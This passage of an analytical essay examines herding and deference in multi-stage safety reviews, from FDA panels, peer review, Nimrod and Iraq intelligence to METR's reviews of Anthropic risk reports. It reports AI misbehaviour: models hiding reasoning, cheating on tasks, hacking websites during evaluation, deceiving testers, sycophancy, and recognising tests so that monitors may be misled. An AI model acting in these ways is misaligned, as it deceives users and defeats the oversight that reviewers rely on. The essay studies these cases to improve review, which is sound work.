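*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who expect to hear others' votes before casting their own can stay quiet during the discussion. Once members had to vote simultaneously, they had more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues knew.

To test this, the researchers measured how widely the words in each meeting's transcript ranged in meaning. Discussions became broader after 2007. Members also shared speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions at one another (9.9% of all questions, up from 8.0%). The broader discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting procedure was not statistically significant.

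If this is right, some of what Newham and Midjord count as herding may be agreement that formed during a narrow discussion, before anyone voted. Sequential review may also have a drawback that the cascade models leave out, which is that reviewers who know they will see a colleague's verdict may ask fewer questions, leaving the whole group with less evidence.

Committees gave better advice after the change, according to the same study. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those reviewed under the old procedure later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 3.4% under the new one. But those percentages represent only six and five drugs, respectively. The newer drugs have also had less time for problems to emerge, and after an adjustment for this the difference in withdrawals was not significant. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning,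 the FDA's strongest safety label, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%, and that difference remained significant after the adjustment.

All committees switched at once, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around the same time. The researchers controlled for members' financial conflicts and got similar results using only the three years on either side of the change, but they cannot rule out every other cause.

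*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005, and found that members who spoke or voted later were more likely to be in the minority, which is the opposite of what simple herding would produce. However, the analysis left out unanimous votes, in which the whole panel might have followed the first few voters.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimates that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate, so the evidence above is not a reason to keep experts apart. The 2007 reform kept the discussion and encouraged chairs to draw out everyone's views before the vote.

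### Conditions that disappear in the count

One advantage of voting aloud was that members could qualify their answers. Urfalino and Costa found votes such as "a small yes" and "a barely yes" in the transcripts. The next person learns much more from such answers than from a plain yes, as they would from stated odds in the review of Larch. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, considered having members vote on a scale, for example from one to nine. It found the idea intriguing but too novel and formalistic to recommend.

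The final tally left out many of these qualifications. In February 2005, after the manufacturer had withdrawn Vioxx, a joint committee voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting it back on the market. Four of the 17 approved it only with conditions, such as limits on the dose and on how long doctors could prescribe it. Urfalino and Costa argue that a "yes, but" is often closer to "no, unless". If the committee had counted those four votes separately, the result would have been 13 in favour, 15 against and four in favour with conditions. Of the 38 pre-reform votes they studied, this was the only one in which conditional answers decided the outcome, but it was also one of the most controversial.

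After the reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4%. Some undecided members may previously have followed earlier voters, although the transcripts cannot confirm this.

### Scientists who see other reviewers' scores

Grant reviewers usually score a proposal alone, so researchers can record a first opinion and then test what changes it. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues did this in a real competition run with Harvard Medical School in 2017. They recruited 277 medical faculty members to score 47 short research proposals from 1 to 8. They then showed most reviewers an invented range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, that was entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers could then change their scores, but only the original scores counted towards the awards.

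Reviewers who saw other scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, and about 87% of those changes were by a single point. In a control group whose members saw only their own scores again, nobody changed a score in any of the 30 reviews.

Everyone was anonymous, so reviewers had little reason to protect a reputation. They seem to have treated the other scores as information, which was reasonable because they did not know the scores were invented. Under a simple statistical model, they should have adjusted their own scores at least slightly every time, unless they believed they were far better judges than everyone else. Like many players in the urn experiments, these experts gave their own opinions more weight than they should have in theory.

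Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was largest in male-dominated fields. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Citation counts had almost no relation to how close a reviewer's original score was to the average of the others, so the researchers found no sign that highly cited reviewers kept their scores because they were more accurate. When reviewers revise their views after seeing each other's, the opinions of high-status members may get more weight than they deserve.

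*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) added a second competition with higher stakes, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals for awards of up to $50,000. This time the invented scores were low, medium or high regardless of the reviewer's own score. The paper combines these results with those from 2017, so it is only partly a new test of the earlier findings.

Lower scores had more influence than higher ones. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this gap comes from reviewers who had given a proposal the highest or lowest possible mark, since in the first competition they could see scores on only one side of their own. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could see either higher or lower ones, the shifts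 were 0.63 down and 0.56 up. That difference is well within the margin of error, though it widened when Lane and colleagues compared each reviewer's responses across several proposals.

The reviewers' explanations show that they went back to the proposal more often after seeing lower scores than after seeing scores like their own. After seeing lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the merits of the proposal, often with weaknesses they had not mentioned before. After seeing scores like their own, only 62% did. In many of the other comments, reviewers said only that they were confident or agreed with everyone else.

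Later reviewers at an AI company mostly see agreement. On these figures, an approval would shift a doubtful reviewer by about half a point on an eight- or nine-point scale, enough to change a borderline verdict but not a firm one. The effect could be larger in a company, though, because the scientists had all recorded their own scores before seeing anyone else's.

### Who opens the discussion

Scientists also influence each other when they talk. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first speaker has too much influence. They ran the trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers submit written reviews before discussing each submission online. If the first speaker sways the others, a submission should do better when its strongest supporter opens the discussion.

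The researchers randomly divided borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed into two groups. For one group, they asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and then asked the least favourable to contribute. For the other group, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers mattered because many reviewers never join a discussion. Without the second request, the favourable reviewer might have taken part more often in one group, and that alone could have changed the decisions.

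The trial found no evidence of herding. Stelmakh and colleagues had anticipated that herding might not occur because reviewing a paper requires careful analysis, which may leave less room for quickly imitating others, and because the reviewers had already committed themselves in writing.

The result applies only to the order of speaking. Reviewers in both groups could read one another's reviews, so they may have influenced each other in the same ways in both. The researchers cite other work in which reviewers moved towards the average of the initial scores. They also describe a study in which pairs of doctors judged the quality of medical care. Discussion made the members of a pair agree more with each other but no more with other pairs, so the extra agreement probably did not mean that they had found the right answer.

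There is less evidence on how organisations should use the opinions they collect. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), a review of experiments on peer review, Boudreau concludes that researchers have hardly explored how to combine individual evaluations into decisions. He also finds that peer review is more reliable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. That is mildly encouraging for release reviews, whose main purpose is to stop unsafe models.

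### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. This danger had been present in the design for decades, and three organisations had recently taken part in a review that should have found it.

The review was a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was responsible for accepting the safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have given them the best chance of preventing the accident.

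Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team did not examine the work closely enough to notice. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. All three assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

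QinetiQ's role comes very close to collapse, since an adviser who has not read the file will approve it whatever it contains. But it was not an information cascade, in which reviewers set aside their own evidence, because QinetiQ never gathered any. Cymek's second inspectors also made less effort, but they still searched.

The project team also missed a later warning. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and the team completed the safety case a few months later without recognising what the incident implied about the risk of fire. Fresh public evidence can in theory break a run of approvals, but only if someone connects it with the approval.

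### Intelligence on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that the evidence available in 2002 did not support most of the estimate's main judgements.

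One problem it identified was "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the earlier doubts. If an analyst is 70% sure of one claim, and 70% sure of a second claim provided that the first is true, the chance that both are true is 49%. An analyst who treats the first claim as settled will still report the second at 70%. With a third such step, the true figure falls to 34%.

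A presidential commission that studied the same failure in 2005 gave a good example. Analysts saw certain tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots in satellite images and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. When these movements seemed to increase, they inferred that Iraq had started making the weapons again. But the trucks also had ordinary uses, such as fighting fires, and the movements may have seemed to increase only because the United States was taking more pictures.

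The agencies dropped more doubts when they wrote a public version of the estimate. The Senate committee found that they had removed phrases such as "we judge", which turned opinions into statements of fact, and had left out much of the disagreement between agencies. As with the conditional votes on Vioxx, readers at the next stage received the conclusion without the reservations.

The committee found layering in only a few significant parts of the estimate, and it gave more prominence to a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Shared evidence also contributed, because most of the detail about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, to whom American intelligence officers had almost no direct access. Several agencies could have judged his claims separately and still made the same mistake.

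Some reviewers disagreed with the Central Intelligence Agency about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The agency believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for conventional rockets. The Senate committee later agreed with the specialists. The State Department's intelligence bureau had no centrifuge experts, so it chose to defer to the Energy Department's. It reached the right answer because those specialists best understood the evidence.

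### Why inquiries cannot give a rate

Investigators with access to documents and witnesses can discover what voting records don't show, such as whether an adviser had read a report. But they only investigate reviews that were followed by a failure. Other aircraft may have had equally poor safety cases and never crashed.

Suppose reviewers in one industry defer in 10% of safety reviews, and deference makes a disaster nine times as likely. In a second industry, they defer in 50% of reviews, and deference does not affect the risk. In both industries, half of all disasters will follow a review in which reviewers deferred. An investigator who studied only the disasters could not tell how common deference is or how much harm it does.

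Hindsight adds to the problem because, once investigators know that a fuel leak destroyed the aircraft, an open question about fuel leaks looks like an obvious warning, even though the reviewers saw it among many other open questions. The Nimrod and Iraq inquiries are good evidence that experts can fail in these ways when the stakes are high. The best available rate is still the 9% of FDA votes, which comes from committees whose members had all spent the day hearing the same evidence.

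### Where experts deferred and where they did not

Formal independence was a poor guide to how reviewers behaved. QinetiQ was formally the independent adviser but endorsed work it had not read. The Energy Department's specialists worked for the same government as the analysts they contradicted, but they knew enough about centrifuges to judge the tubes themselves. An AI company that hires an external reviewer should therefore ask what the reviewer will examine, as well as who pays them.

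Reviewers who had already written down an opinion were fairly hard to sway. The conference reviewers showed no sign of following the first speaker, and the grant reviewers kept their original scores slightly more than half the time, even when everyone else appeared to disagree. FDA members who voted in turn had not recorded an opinion first, and about half of them took earlier votes into account. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that recording a first opinion protects against deference.

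In the cases that both inquiries examined, people were already confident of the answer before the review began, and reviewers were deferential. The Nimrod had flown for decades, and nearly everyone believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so a reviewer who found nothing alarming had little reason to look harder. AI companies could easily develop the same attitude after several releases without a serious accident.

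## The public record of frontier model reviews

AI companies publish the results of many safety tests, but they rarely reveal who approved a model, who objected, or in what order the approvals came. The fullest public account of a reviewer at work comes from METR, which has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR is an external reviewer and has no veto. It lists its disagreements with Anthropic one by one and describes what it saw and when. For two of its first three reviews, it also published versions from before and after Anthropic's revisions.

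### October 2025: a corrected claim about training

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by secretly undermining safety research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

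METR had plenty of opportunity to defer. On 20 August it received Anthropic's draft, which included the conclusion, and soon afterwards it received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. A few METR staff had already helped to shape the document they would review by giving informal feedback on earlier drafts.

But METR also received much of the evidence. It read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, saw samples of data from the company's alignment tests, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down.

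Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This exchange is the clearest public example of a later reviewer adding information to a review. It did not change the verdict, but it gave later readers a more accurate account of the evidence.

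An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully uncertain without threatening the main conclusion. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* confirms that the company edited the text in response to both reviews, and some issues in METR's final list were new, so the drop does not mean that METR gave up half its objections. METR also wrote that Anthropic's check before publication had not changed the review's conclusions or tone. But METR gave only totals for the earlier version, so an outsider cannot match each missing issue to a change in Anthropic's report.

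METR could not check everything. It wanted to interview several employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but interviewed only one. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on METR's own collection of misbehaving AI agents, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the agents' behaviour did not closely match what the monitors were designed to detect. That may have been a good reason, but the decision left METR relying on Anthropic's evidence about the monitors.

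### March 2026: agreement after weeks of public use

Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. In response, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had mostly considered how dangerous goals might arise from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, although such goals might also arise earlier in training. After dropping that issue, METR raised its rating of the claim about training from "mostly agree" to "agree".

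This time outsiders can judge the changes because METR published both versions. It recommended that readers refer to the first, which reviews the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

Some of METR's reactions show that it read the evidence closely. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

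In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. This and other examples of misbehaviour, some from independent researchers, made METR doubt that Anthropic's alignment assessment had caught everything. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from that assessment. METR rated its agreement with that claim "uncertain", its lowest rating in the review.

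METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before release cannot have this evidence. It is also weak evidence about rare or hidden behaviour, and it depends on somebody looking for incidents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

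Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it. The only redaction reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. The veto right could still influence a reviewer who hopes to work with the company again. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of confidential information.

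### May 2026: the missing survey answer

METR's third review covered the risk that AI could automate dangerous research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the wider risk was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

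The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Of the 16 respondents, three initially answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

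In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, but complained that it lacked a detailed description of the follow-up. Anthropic then supplied more information, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* therefore called the company's summary inaccurate, since fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not given an answer. METR had repeated the error in March because it relied on Anthropic's account, and the added disclosure allowed it to make the correction in May.

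Anthropic followed up only with employees who had given alarming answers. It didn't ask the others to reconsider, though some might have misread the question and understated the risk, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. Employees might also have felt pressure to give a low-risk answer in a direct conversation. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

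Even a perfect count would have shown little, because the most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also criticised the survey's framing, because one table had questions about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

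METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. A second reviewer's agreement is most useful when it rests on separate evidence, as METR's did, but it came months after the release, when Anthropic had already made its decision on much weaker grounds.

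As in March, METR wrote two versions and directed readers to the first. The second left out one significant and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

### Deference or real scrutiny?

METR rated its agreement with each main claim in the three reports. In the final versions of its reviews, the ratings were:

| Review | Claims rated | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
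|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A sceptic will notice that the last column is empty. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties could lead to reputational herding. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to see private evidence, which gives it another reason to avoid a serious quarrel.

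However, three agreements in a row are weak evidence of deference. Even if METR rejected half of the main conclusions it examined, it would accept three in a row one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If it rejected one in five, it would accept three in a row about half the time. The reports may also have been right about the level of risk.

The content of the reviews is more informative. A reviewer who simply deferred would approve whatever the evidence showed, but METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's own evidence. This statement is hypothetical, but a reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish it. The corrected claim about training in October 2025 is stronger evidence of scrutiny, because METR's question led Anthropic to change its account of the facts.

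A milder kind of deference remains possible. METR read Anthropic's conclusion first and then judged which objections were serious enough to undermine it. In March, METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, yet it agreed that the overall risk was very low. Other evidence may justify agreeing despite that doubt, but METR might have found the doubt more troubling if it had not already read Anthropic's reassuring conclusion. Its published reviews don't show whether this happened, because METR did not record a verdict before reading Anthropic's.

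### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not, according to Mowshowitz and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of the report that autumn, under very different conditions.

The first was a fairly light review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto over publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. With no other evidence, they could find weak arguments in Anthropic's account but were unlikely to discover that a reported fact was wrong.

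In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did, and promised that METR would publish its results. For the second review, METR received the private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

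Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The disagreement matters because crossing that threshold could make external review compulsory for a heavily redacted report.

The disagreement continued an argument from May, when METR had objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it. METR's wider access may have helped it press the point, but AI had also advanced since May, so the change in METR's verdict can't be attributed to access alone.

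The public report also expressed more certainty than its writers had, as did the public estimate on Iraq's weapons. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

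### Testers who felt that something was off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described its review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

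In this account, the testers' doubts reached the people deciding on the update, who gave more weight to the favourable results. Nobody deferred to an earlier stage's approval. Favourable results from tests that don't measure sycophancy provide almost no information about it, even though several of them together can look like strong evidence. The case therefore shows a gap shared by the tests and the difficulty of acting on a vague signal. That difficulty also allows a cascade to form.

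OpenAI wrote this account itself, after the failure, and it concerns a product's everyday behaviour. Reviewers looking for catastrophic risks may take a tester's unease more seriously, but they could be just as unsure what to do with it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported a claim by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had bypassed this board in 2022, when it tested a version of Bing in India that contained an unreleased version of GPT-4.

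Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The board could not have deferred to anyone, because it had no chance to review the tests before they began. Adding a review stage would not solve this problem if people could bypass that stage too.

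Kokotajlo also said that the board did not stop the wider launch after learning of the tests. If so, the board may have been reluctant to oppose tests that had already happened, but its reasons are not public.

Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman later told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer did not confirm this.

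These reports come largely from one side of a dispute that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. Toner has said publicly that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes more than once. OpenAI has pointed to an outside law firm's finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not establish what the joint board approved. The joint board's records could establish that, but they are not public.

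If Hagey's account is right, the directors risked deferring to approvals that did not exist. They had received a verdict without supporting documents, and the error was discovered because one director asked for the documents.

### An external reviewer who advised against release

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. When deception would help the model achieve its goals, it deceived people often enough that Apollo advised against deploying that version inside or outside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the Claude 4 system card, the technical report released with the model that May.

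Anthropic did not release the version Apollo tested. It wrote that Apollo's findings broadly matched its own observations. It linked much of the problem to early versions' readiness to follow harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed this before release. Many of Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and the model's attempts at deception would probably have failed in practice.

Apollo did not defer. It used its own tests and gave an unfavourable verdict while Anthropic could still change the model. But Anthropic then changed the version Apollo had tested, and the system card does not give Apollo's view of the final version, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the changes were enough.

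Apollo's findings reached a later reviewer, METR. While METR was preparing its October 2025 review, Anthropic allowed it to speak to Apollo about the early version. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model and what the company had done to remove it.

### When a model suspects a test

METR's most persistent concern was that Claude might recognise when it was being tested. In October 2025, it argued that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that this affected its alignment tests. In March 2026, it expected that Opus 4.6 could tell that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and called for more work on how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic listed the same possibility as a limitation of its August Risk Report.

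The problem has since become harder to dismiss. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. But if it behaves better when it suspects one, the results will mislead every review stage that relies on them, as they could in the imaginary review of Larch.

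An outside tester can usually provide separate evidence but may not do so here, because the model may recognise the outsider's test too. The institute's figure comes from such a test. Monitoring the model in ordinary use would avoid some of the problem, but most of that evidence becomes available only after a company has begun to use or release the model.

### Staff doubts in late 2026

Reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI now work among colleagues who openly question whether the next models should be released. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. According to Axios, both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal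 tests.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

The report shows that some people inside these companies still have doubts despite repeated approvals. It does not establish whether they take part in release reviews or whether their objections reach the reviewers. These models were also still unreleased, so there was no final approval to defer to. If a company later released one with no objection on file, that would suggest that reviewers had kept doubts to themselves, unless new safeguards had changed their minds.

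### The premises against the cases

The table compares the cases with the four premises of the argument for collapse. The last column gives the main reason each case does or does not fit them.

| Case | 1. Earlier verdict known first | 2. Less than the full evidence | 3. Earlier verdict outweighed own signal | 4. Incentives did not favour dissent | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Yes | Partly | No sign of it | Mixed | Careful study of mostly shared evidence |
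| METR, March 2026 | Yes | Partly | Possible, but not shown | Mixed; Anthropic had a veto over publication | Shared evidence, plus weeks of public use |
| METR, May 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Mixed; Anthropic had a veto over publication | Separate evidence, after the release |
| METR, November 2026 | Yes | Much less so | No; METR differed on the threshold | Mixed | Agreement on risk, disagreement on the threshold |
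| GPT-4o update | Test results, not an approval | The tests missed sycophancy | Good results outweighed testers' doubts | Unknown | A shared gap in the evidence |
| Bing tests in India | No prior review | No prior review | No prior review | Unknown | Microsoft bypassed the stage |
| Reported approvals of GPT-4 additions (disputed) | Yes | Yes | Not for the director who checked | Unknown | Directors heard a verdict without documents |
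| Apollo and early Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Apollo ran its own tests | No | Unknown | Apollo disagreed |

The first premise holds in every METR review, and the second holds at least partly in most of them. The argument for collapse also depends on the third, which none of these cases clearly supports. That may be because cases where it holds are the least likely to become public, since a reviewer who sets aside a private doubt and approves a model leaves the same record as one who had no doubt.

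OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish what their advisory groups, executives or directors thought before they learned earlier verdicts. They also do not publish how many models each stage has examined, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested.

The public cases are an unrepresentative sample. METR's reviews exist because Anthropic agreed to them, and the Deployment Safety Board episodes became public through former insiders. The record probably omits disagreements that reviewers settled quietly before release, whether by fixing the model or by giving in.

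Even the most open arrangement so far has kept much of the evidence private. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Still, their position is much like that of a late reviewer who receives a verdict and only part of the evidence behind it.

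## Using one model's approval to clear the next

A company rarely reviews a new model from scratch. If the model closely resembles one the company has already cleared, reviewers may skip some tests and rely on the earlier approval. This is a second kind of deference. Carla, the third reviewer of Larch, deferred to colleagues who had examined the same model, whereas reviewers who clear Larch's successor because Larch passed are deferring to a verdict on a different model. A mistake in that verdict can spread to every later model whose approval relies on it.

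### Rules that allow a lighter review

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that it plans to release publicly, but it applies lighter requirements to many smaller releases. OpenAI often makes new versions of a model by distilling it (training another model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantizing it (storing it with less numerical precision). If the original did not cross a High threshold, the new version "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capabilities have increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

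The framework does apply to a distilled model or a small update whose capabilities rise unexpectedly. But finding such a rise requires testing the model, and the framework's rules on which models to test set no minimum check for exempt ones. OpenAI also reuses safeguards, and thinks that most releases may need "few new safeguards and associated stress-testing". This saves work, but a flaw in a shared safeguard would affect every model that relies on it.

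Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis of a new release only if the model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", but its October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Within a Risk Report, Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, so the rule will matter most once those releases resume.

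The European Union has the most detailed rule. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out steps that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. Three conditions apply to the new model:

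1. After a search for possible risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

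To use a model as a reference, the company must also know enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Normally the company must also have completed a full risk assessment of the reference model and sent the report to the EU's AI Office. But a model already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment.

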